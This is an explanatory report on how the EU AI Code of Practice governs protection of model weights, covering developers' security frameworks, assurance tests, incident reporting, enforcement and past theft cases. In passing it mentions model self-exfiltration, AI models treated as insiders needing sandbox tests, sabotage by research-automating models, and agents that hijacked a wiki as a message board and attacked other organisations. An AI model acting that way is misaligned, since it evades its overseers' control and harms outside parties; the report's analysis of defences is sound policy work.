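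In a 100-day training run that uses the same amount of computation every day, the last three doublings of total computation end on days 25, 50 and 100. If a company tested only on those days, a model could enter a new tier on day 51 and the company would not find out for seven weeks. A thief who copied the weights on day 80 would face only the protections for the lower tier. The company can test more often, or guard the whole run at the level it expects to need at the end. The second option is safer, and it fits the requirement that the Security Goal take expected capabilities into account.

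Some protections take so long to build that a company has to start well before any test shows a need for them, so it must rely on the forecasts in its Framework to decide when to begin. Developers using METR's template give the dates by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching a new tier. Suppose a company's dates are 6, 12 and 20 months away, and its new data-centre controls will take nine months to build. Even if it starts today, its forecast implies roughly a 30% chance that the model will reach the tier before the controls are ready. If it starts three months from now, the chance is 50%.

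Under Measure 1.3 of the Code, a signatory whose security work is late should find out before the model reaches the tier. Signatories must reassess their Framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and consider how they expect to develop and use their models over the following 12 months. If they risk falling short of the Framework, they must make a plan to correct this.

### When a model outruns its protections

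Reaching a tier early does not in itself breach the Code. The company must decide whether the risk is still acceptable under the criteria in its Framework. If those criteria call for protections that are not ready, the risk is unacceptable, and Measure 4.2 bars the company from proceeding with the model's development, sale or use until it has dealt with the problem. The company must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

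Measure 4.2 first lists steps such as withholding or withdrawing the model from the market, which do little against theft. A model kept off the market is still on the company's servers, and pausing training only stops the weights from becoming more valuable. To reduce the risk of theft, the company has to protect the weights it already has. For example, it can move the latest checkpoint to fewer, better-guarded machines, close most interfaces to it and delete spare copies. It could also delete the checkpoint and return to an earlier one, but it would lose the training done in between.

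The company may still need to run the model during the pause, because Measure 4.2 requires another round of risk assessment, which normally includes tests. The ban on "use" therefore probably doesn't cover those tests.

Measure 4.2 makes no exception for competition, so a signatory cannot continue training with inadequate security even if a less careful rival is about to overtake it. However, each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

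In November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to wait for better protections. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as a delay to the model's release, but *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company is delaying training, by at least six weeks. Delaying training leaves a thief less to steal than delaying only the release, because in the latter case the finished weights sit on Anthropic's servers in the meantime. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

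### Who has signed

As of September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the running list on the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Many of them probably have no model with systemic risk, so the security commitment would have no practical effect on them for now.

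xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that opts out of a chapter cannot use the Code to demonstrate compliance in that area. xAI can therefore use the Code to demonstrate compliance on weight security, but has to show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic were among the first signatories of the Code, but Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list, although that alone does not show that they refused.

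### What eight developers have published

Most large developers have published their own safety frameworks, some before the Code existed. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches public statements from more than a dozen companies to the measures in the Code's third draft. These statements may differ from the unredacted Frameworks that signatories must give the AI Office, so a vague public promise does not prove a breach, although it gives outsiders nothing to check.

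The table gives the date of each version described. Companies revise these documents often, and Google has published a newer version than the one listed.

| Developer | Document and date | Attackers or security level named | What triggers stronger security | Compared with the Code's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) and Frontier Safety Roadmap (October 2026) | "Most attackers"; SL4 only as a recommendation for the industry | Help with chemical or biological weapons; automated research | Too vague to compare, with more ambitious plans |
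| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Insiders; no specific outside attacker | None stated for security | Many of the listed measures, but no checkable goal |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3 (September 2025) | SL2 to SL4 | Critical capabilities in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | Less at SL2, similar at SL3, more at SL4 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Most cybercrime groups, and insiders | High risk in weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy | Similar, but only from the high-risk level |
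| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | A motivated non-state actor | None stated for security | Similar outside attacker, without a stated budget or team size |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) | Unauthorised access in general | Critical capabilities in weapons, cyberattacks or AI research | No checkable attacker |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Hacking and theft in general | High or critical risk in cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons | Not a signatory; no checkable attacker |
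| Mistral | No comparable framework as of 2025 | None | None | Nothing public to check |

Google's September 2025 version is the easiest to compare with the Code because it uses RAND's levels. It recommends SL2 for models that reach its critical levels for weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that automate it. SL2 is below the Code's minimum, so Google, as a signatory, has to exceed its own recommendation for the models it assigns to SL2. Its SL4 recommendation is well above that minimum.

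Microsoft promises protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders once a model reaches "high" risk, a standard close to SL3. At the "critical" level, it expects to need hardened workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It acknowledges that security practices need more work before they can protect such models. The Code, however, requires that first level of protection for any systemic-risk model it covers, including those below Microsoft's "high" level.

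xAI takes the opposite approach and makes one claim for all its models. In August 2025 it stated that its security was already sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about them. The February draft had only announced an intention to reach that standard. The newer wording is stronger, but without an account of how xAI tested its defences, outsiders have to take the company's word for it.

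Amazon promises additional security when a model passes a critical capability threshold, but does not specify which attackers that security must stop. Meta's framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) calls the most critical areas. For a model at its highest risk level, Meta promises to stop development, limit access to a few experts and prevent theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition makes this promise weaker than Commitment 6, which requires security to keep the risk acceptable whatever it costs.

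Mistral signed an international pledge in Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety framework, but was not among the 12 companies whose frameworks METR counted in 2025. The Code does not always require publication, so Mistral may have given the AI Office a detailed Framework without publishing it.

### OpenAI's measures without a target

The security measures in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary it published on 28 May 2026, closely follow Appendix 4. They include encrypted weights, inspections of buildings, rate limits, staff screening, and sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections. OpenAI also lists approval by several people as a control on access to weights, although Appendix 4 does not require such approval.

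The list is the same for every risk tier, although Measure 1.1 requires the full Framework to describe what changes at each tier. The summary also omits the required estimates of when OpenAI expects to reach the next tier.

OpenAI is also clearer about stopping a release than about stopping development. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. If the risk is acceptable, it may approve further development and internal use. Measure 4.2 requires halting a training run if the risk becomes unacceptable, but the summary does not state that OpenAI would do so.

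OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which it still uses, does link security to capability. The April 2025 version requires stronger security controls for models with "High" capability, and requires OpenAI to halt development at "Critical" capability until it has specified adequate protections. SC Media reports that OpenAI now treats all future models as though they could reach "High" capability in cybersecurity. If OpenAI also applies the matching security controls, every new model should start with the stronger protections.

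The April 2025 version also added a provision that lets OpenAI loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The Code contains no such exception.

On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), its own account of how its practice fits the Code. OpenAI says its two frameworks help turn principles into practical decisions on subjects including safeguards, security and incident response. The account's main example is a programme that gives vetted defenders access to models with strong hacking abilities. That programme concerns who may use the models,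 and the account does not mention protecting weights or name an attacker. It gives outsiders no more evidence about Commitment 6 than the May framework does.

### How Anthropic loosened its promises

Anthropic has published more than most developers about which attackers it plans for, so changes in its promises are easier to see. Until 2026, its policy applied a security standard called ASL-3 to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons.

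The standard had excluded only those insiders who were highly sophisticated and under a state's control. On 14 May 2025, eight days before first applying the standard to a model, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic explained the change by the kinds of harm it wanted to prevent. In its weapons scenario, large numbers of people gain access to an unguarded model, which Anthropic considered more likely through a jailbreak than through theft. It argued that the few employees who might steal the model did not significantly change the risk. In its scenario for automated AI research, the main danger was sabotage by the model, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

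The argument about weapons is weaker than it looks, because one insider who posts the weights online gives everyone permanent access to an unguarded model. Anthropic signed the Code, so it must still plan for skilled insiders. Its policy leaves stricter legal requirements like this one to separate documents.

Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, made a larger change. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic now considers some of its old commitments sensible only if other companies match them. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development.

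The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic recommends it for models that could replace the rare experts needed for new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate research. For the second group, it also recommends insider controls that would restrain even a company's chief executive.

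Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Neither situation includes a close race against at least one careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic says it may pause in other cases too, as it did in November.

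The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had almost no meaningful commitments left on when to release a model, because the company promises a good argument for safety and then judges that argument itself. This is a fair reading of the policy alone, but as a signatory of the Code, Anthropic is also committed to Measure 4.2, which does not depend on what competitors do.

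### Anthropic's next threshold

Under Anthropic's policy, still at version 3.4 in early December 2026, a model reaches the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold also counts as reached if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. Growth compounds, so if a normal year multiplies effective compute by nine, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81.

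In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold reached if automation only made up for a slowdown elsewhere. This makes sense for detecting runaway progress but less sense for deciding when to increase security, because a model that doubles a company's research output is valuable to a thief even if the company's overall progress has not accelerated.

Anthropic sets out its more specific security plans in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public goals and not hard commitments. For now, it aims to stay "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but cannot promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. By January 2027, it wants to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. This monitoring would cover some of the insiders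 that its 2025 standard excluded.

In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its research into extreme security from mid-May to the end of September to focus on more immediate improvements. It doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main systems on isolated networks, though without the physical security to match, to measure how much isolation would slow down work. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

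Anthropic's main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. It thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have met most of its goals by then. However, such a model could arrive several months before the security improvements are due.

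## How are the protections tested, reported and enforced?

Appendix 4.5 of the Code requires signatories to "obtain assurance" that their protections meet the Security Goal, because a developer can describe its security in detail and still be wrong about whether it works. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists seven objectives for this, each with a measure.

| Objective | Listed measure | What the wording leaves open |
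|---|---|---|
| Outside validation of security, "if internal expertise is inadequate" | Regular independent security reviews, "as appropriate" | Who judges the expertise, and how often reviews take place |
| Validation of network and physical access controls | Frequent red-teaming, "as appropriate" | Whether employees can do it, and how much time they get |
| Validation of network software | Bug bounties for public-facing systems, "as appropriate" | The size of the rewards |
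| Validation of protections against insiders | Periodic integrity tests of staff | What counts as a test |
| Easier reporting of security flaws | Secure channels for outsiders | How quickly the company must respond |
| Detection of suspicious activity | Detection software on all networks and devices | What should trigger an alert |
| Timely response | A security team that monitors alerts and handles breaches | The team's size and working hours |

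The tests must show that the Security Goal is met, so they should resemble the attacks described in that goal. A two-week test by two consultants takes four person-weeks, compared with about 260 for a six-month attack by ten professionals. The consultants may find serious flaws, but if they find none, that is little evidence that the protections would withstand the longer attack.

Bug bounties reward outsiders who report flaws. They cover only systems that anyone on the internet can reach, so they don't test the cluster where a developer trains its models. Appendix 4.5 calls for "competitive" programmes, which could mean that the rewards should compete with what criminals would pay. If a company offers EUR 10,000 for a flaw that brings an attacker closer to the weights, a gang with EUR 1 million could outbid it.

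The Code does not define an integrity test. To run one, a company could send employees a fake request from a senior manager for a copy of the weights, and see whether they refuse and report it. This would test the company's protections as well as its employees. A questionnaire about honesty would be cheaper but much less informative. The Code also counts AI models as possible insiders. Neither test works for them, so a signatory must test its sandboxes separately to validate its protections against them.

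Detection software produces false alarms that someone has to check. With 20,000 devices and one false alarm per device per year, a security team gets about 55 a day. At 20 minutes each, checking them takes about 18 hours of work a day, not counting time spent on real attacks.

### Who decides whether expertise is adequate?

The signatory is the first to judge whether its own expertise is adequate. It doesn't have to defend that judgment in its Model Report, because the objective calls for outside reviews only when in-house expertise falls short. A company that considers its experts adequate therefore has no substitute for outside reviews to justify.

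The Code is stricter about tests of what a model can do than about security reviews. Signatories must use independent outside evaluators for these tests unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. If they use none, they must explain in the Model Report which exception applied. A similar explanation for security reviews would take a page or two and let the AI Office question a doubtful decision.

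Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk management and provide them to the AI Office on request. A decision to go without outside reviews should be among them.

Measure 8.1 suggests who inside the company could make that decision. It requires signatories to give someone, such as the head of internal audit, the job of assuring the board that risk management is adequate. If that person assesses the security team's expertise, the team does not assess itself. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study from DG CNECT, the Commission department that includes the AI Office, interprets this part of the Code partly by applying the EU-law principle of *effet utile*, under which a provision should have a practical effect. By the same principle, employing a security team cannot be enough to make expertise "adequate", because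 every leading developer has one and the rule on outside reviews would otherwise never apply.

The Security Goal is a better guide to whether a company has enough experience in-house. A company may have enough to stop a criminal gang, but if it also plans to stop an intelligence service, it needs people who know how such services work, and few private companies have many of them.

When a signatory hires a reviewer, the reviewer must be free of "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory. An ordinary fee can hardly count as dependence, because then no paid reviewer would qualify. A security firm that earned a third of its income from the signatory would be a much more doubtful choice.

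### What the AI Office receives

The Model Report must include the Security Goal, the measures that meet it, a justification for each substitute measure, and any available reports from independent security reviews. It must also describe, at a high level, new or updated protections that the signatory plans for future versions and more advanced models.

Signatories must hand over outside reviews, subject to existing confidentiality obligations. A signatory that promised a reviewer confidentiality, or agreed on it for its own benefit, might therefore leave out a critical review. It can avoid this by stating in the contract that the AI Office may read the review.

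The AI Office normally gets the Model Report by the time the model goes on sale. If the AI Office considers that the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version at once. In the interim version, the signatory must explain why the risks are acceptable, but it may leave out the Security Goal and the list of protections. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office learns how the signatory protects its weights.

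Signatories must update the report when they have reason to think that its case for acceptable risk no longer holds, for example after a serious incident. For their most capable models, they must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools are unchanged. So if a company moved an unchanged model to a less secure data centre, it would have to notice for itself that the move had undermined its case for acceptable risk.

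### What the public sees

Under Measure 10.2, the public gets at most a summary, without details that would weaken security or reveal sensitive commercial information. Signatories don't have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as a suitable reference model.

Some secrecy is sensible, because a list of the devices that hold the weights, or of flaws the company has not yet fixed, would save an attacker months of work. Knowing that an outside firm tested the defences in March would probably help an attacker less. A company could also publish the kinds of attackers it plans for. This would deter weaker attackers and somewhat encourage stronger ones, but the strongest would probably investigate the defences anyway.

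*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind developers' safety claims, such as when to stop testing. Developers would remain free to make those choices, but outsiders could see them. For weight security, the taxonomy could include who decided that outside reviews were unnecessary and how long the last red-teaming exercise took.

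### The safety of the reports

The AI Office gets the unredacted version, except where national security law requires a signatory to remove something. Over time, the office will hold descriptions of most leading developers' defences, including where each company departs from the standard list. A spy who stole these files would learn which company to attack and where to start, though the files would not contain any weights.

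Measure 7.7 lets signatories deliver the report through "a sufficiently secure channel specified by the AI Office", which protects it in transit. Once the report arrives, the AI Act's confidentiality rules require the Commission to protect the information with adequate cybersecurity. The Code does not specify which attackers the Commission's own systems must withstand, although intelligence services have strong reasons to target them.

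A signatory can limit the damage if its report leaks by describing what each protection does and how the company tested it, but leaving out passwords, network addresses and exact locations. The report would still be complete, because Measure 7.3 requires a description of the protections, not the information needed to operate them. The AI Office could examine the most sensitive details on the company's premises, so that no second copy exists.

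### Five days to report a theft

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Measure 9.3 of the Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights or self-exfiltration. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten to report a death.

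The five days are probably calendar days, since the Code specifies "business days" elsewhere. They start when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, or suspects this "with reasonable likelihood". A company that finds unexplained copies of its weights on an outside server therefore can't wait for forensic proof before reporting the incident.

If a thief copies the weights on 1 March and the company finds out on 20 March, it must send an initial report by 25 March with the dates, the harm, the chain of events and its response so far. The full analysis of the cause can come later. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, so the first is due by 22 April. If it resolves the incident on 1 June, the final report is due by 31 July.

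An incident counts as resolved once the company has put the harm right, "if possible", and dealt with the related systemic risks. The words "if possible" matter for stolen weights, because the company cannot get them back.

The report will nearly always come too late to stop the theft. It can still help the AI Office prepare for misuse of the model and find out whether the same group is attacking other developers.

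### Incidents that could escape the deadline

The reporting deadlines in Measure 9.3 probably cover an ordinary theft of model weights, although the wording is awkward. The deadlines apply if the "involvement of their model" led to the breach, so a signatory could argue that they cover only breaches caused by its model, not thefts of it. That argument is weak, because the glossary's definition of exfiltration includes the transfer of weights by "an unauthorised actor".

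If a thief copies the weights but has not yet used them, a signatory could claim that the theft is not a serious incident. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own.

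Theft alone may still be reportable, however, for two reasons. The theft of a model worth hundreds of millions of euros could count as serious harm to property, even though the company still has its copy. The Code also lists theft of weights separately from harm to property, so signatories are evidently not meant to wait for further damage. A cautious company would report the theft within five days.

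The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a similar gap for misbehaving models. OpenAI's agents used the wiki as a message board without stealing anything or causing measurable harm, so no deadline clearly applied. The article adds that Article 55 applies once a provider places a model on the market, so the dispute over in-house models also affects whether a company must report the theft of an unreleased one. Bastians and Herbosch consider the Hugging Face incident reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. The gap is smaller for signatories because Commitment 9 covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle".

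An attempted theft that the company stops in time is a "near miss" and has no reporting deadline of its own. The company may still have to update its Model Report if the attempt undermines its case that the risk is acceptable. It probably would if the thief had copied half the weights before an alarm went off.

Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI systems break out. This claim is too broad for signatories whose weights have been stolen, but fair for incidents that fall into these gaps. Companies have sometimes volunteered information. In a report carried by Euronext, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the July incidents before the incidents became public.

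An incident report can be prompt but still inadequate. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not tell journalists when OpenAI's report on the wiki had arrived, but he said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and have to be precise about the measures a company plans to take (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

### The first information requests

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU.

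Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in an interview that the Commission wanted to know above all how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models. She also wanted to see good cybersecurity and physical protection. Euractiv published the interview in French on 26 August as *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Other questions covered outside evaluators' access to models, how developers handle security advice from outsiders, and monitoring after release.

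Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Borak (2026) reported that there were more than 30, in the United States, Europe and Asia, and *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reported that the Commission confirmed the number on 1 September. But far fewer companies may have had to answer questions about theft. Euractiv linked the figure of more than 30 to the copyright questions, and Regnier described copyright and transparency as a separate strand from safety and security.

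The requests went mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office, though Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received one. Still, in August some companies with the most valuable weights may have had only informal conversations about protecting them, where a vague answer carries less legal risk than it would in reply to a request.

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests. The AI Office sent them because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In Dublin, Virkkunen said the AI Office's requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". She had listed the same subjects in August, but this time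 she did not mention theft.

The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and other practices in response. By early December the companies had replied and the Commission was assessing their answers. It may open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

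Neither the questions nor the replies are fully public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company explained convincingly how it protects its weights. The possible investigations concern AI agents that attacked other organisations, not a theft of weights. They could still lead the Commission to examine sandboxes and network controls, which also protect weights.

### What the Commission can do with the answers

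A company that ignores an information request may receive another, and can be fined if it still does not reply. It can also be fined for false, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can test models, or have others test them, and order a company to reduce risks. Before giving such an order, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This suits security well because a company could commit to a list of improvements with deadlines.

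The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could owe up to EUR 600 million. Even a 5% chance of that fine would have an expected cost of EUR 30 million, about the price of the extra chips in the earlier example of confidential computing. The threat of a fine can therefore justify expensive protections for a company of that size, provided it believes the Commission would notice their absence.

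The difficult part of enforcement is noticing when protections are inadequate. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate models and request access to them through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. An evaluator who uses the interface learns how the model answers but not who can copy its files. To judge the security of the weights, the AI Office needs documents, logs and test reports, most of which come from the company.

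The AI Office also needs people who can read the documents companies submit. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 employees work on AI safety. These employees cover much more than the protection of weights. By comparison, RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for at least two dozen security staff at a single company.

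ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Commission, and by 10 September it had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for testing. Those tests can show how well the models attack computer systems, which affects how much damage a thief could do with them, but not how well the companies guard the weights. The AI Office has also set up a whistleblower tool, which may be more useful for checking weight security because employees can report problems that no document mentions, such as a forgotten backup.

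Critics want the Commission to check more for itself. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims and to follow up the information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) had already reported criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement.

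Verifying the protection of weights can be fairly simple. The AI Office could pick ten entries from a company's register of copies and ask for proof that they are encrypted, then request a search of the company's storage for large files missing from the register. It could also ask for the full report of the last red-teaming exercise, including how far the testers got. A few specialists could do this for the small number of companies with leading models.

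Hungary has suggested going further by placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers, as Martino Lena notes. Such a team could watch an exercise as it happens and talk to the engineers who run the servers. But its members would have access to sensitive resources, which would make them possible insiders under the Code. The background checks listed in the Code cover only employees and contractors, so the EU and the developer would have to agree on who vets the team.

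## What is known about thefts and attempted thefts of model weights?

Several companies have lost control of model weights, but the known leaks involve smaller models. There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of weights from a model above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Leading developers have lost code, chip designs and internal messages, and competitors have copied some of their models' abilities by collecting the models' answers.

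The table lists the main cases and the objective in Appendix 4 of the Code most relevant to each. Most of the cases happened before the Code existed, so the last column shows only which kind of protection might have helped.

| Case | Who took it | What they took | Time until the company knew | Most relevant objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Unidentified intruder | Weights and source code | Days at most | Preventing unauthorised network access |
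| Meta, 2023 | Unidentified person, probably an approved recipient | All the weights of LLaMA | Days at most | Preventing copying to unmanaged devices |
| Mistral, 2024 | A customer's employee | Compressed weights of an older model | About three days from the public upload | Accountability over all copies |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Outsider, whom OpenAI believed to be a private individual | Design details from internal messages | Not disclosed | Preventing unauthorised network access |
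| Google, 2022–2023 | Software engineer | More than 1,000 files on chips and data centres | 19 months | Detecting suspicious activity |
| xAI, 2025 | Engineer, according to xAI | Code, according to xAI | At most 34 days | Detecting suspicious activity |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Nobody (accidental exposure) | Nearly 2,000 source code files | About three hours | None specific to code |

### Leaked weights

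The clearest case of an outsider stealing model weights is the October 2022 breach of NovelAI, a small company that sells an image generator. An intruder got into its code repositories, and the weights of its models soon appeared on file-sharing networks. People began running them on home computers. NovelAI confirmed the breach but could not stop the files from circulating.

The weights of Meta's first LLaMA large language model leaked without anyone having to break into the company. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, and two US senators wrote to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the leak had happened. That July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

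Mistral's leak also came from someone outside the company who had a legitimate copy. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an older model. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a leak to its recipient. Mensch suggested that the user credit Mistral but did not demand that they delete the files.

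Encrypting the stored files would not have prevented either leak, because the recipients needed readable weights to run the models. The developers could have kept the weights on their own servers and given researchers and customers access through an interface.

Commitment 6 would not have applied to either model, because both were small by the AI Act's standards. Meta trained the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, or one eighteenth of the threshold for systemic risk. Mistral built its model on the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, so it was probably well below the threshold too.

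### The Google engineer

The most fully documented theft from a leading AI developer involved information about chips and data centres. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI supercomputers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until May 2023. He copied the contents into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs. Google monitored transfers from its network, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

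A Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer in mid-2022, at about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023 he had also founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to develop software for training large models. He did not tell Google about the job offer or the company.

Google first noticed a later batch of files, which Ding uploaded on 2 December 2023 while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google searched his network history and found the earlier uploads only after it learned, on 29 December, that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Surveillance footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a US office on three days when he was abroad.

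The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he downloaded them after signing the statement on 8 December. Suspending his network access would not have stopped him, because the files were already in his personal account. If Google had searched his earlier uploads the day he signed, it might have found the files before he downloaded them.

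A background check when Google hired Ding would probably have found nothing, since he began taking files three years later. Pasting data into a notes app, as he did, would not work for a leading model's weights because they are far too large. But documents and code are small enough that an employee can take them without exceeding the limits that would catch a transfer of weights.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to one year minus one day in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000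 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. How much Google lost in practice is also unclear. In Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), Ding's lawyer says he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. Prosecutors presented evidence that he had told investors he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

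### xAI's former engineer

xAI makes similar allegations against Xuechen Li, who joined in February 2024 as one of about 20 initial engineers. In its complaint, as PPC Land reports, xAI alleges that Li uploaded proprietary data to personal storage on 25 July 2025, three days before resigning to take a job at OpenAI. xAI sued him on 28 August. Its lawyers say he admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

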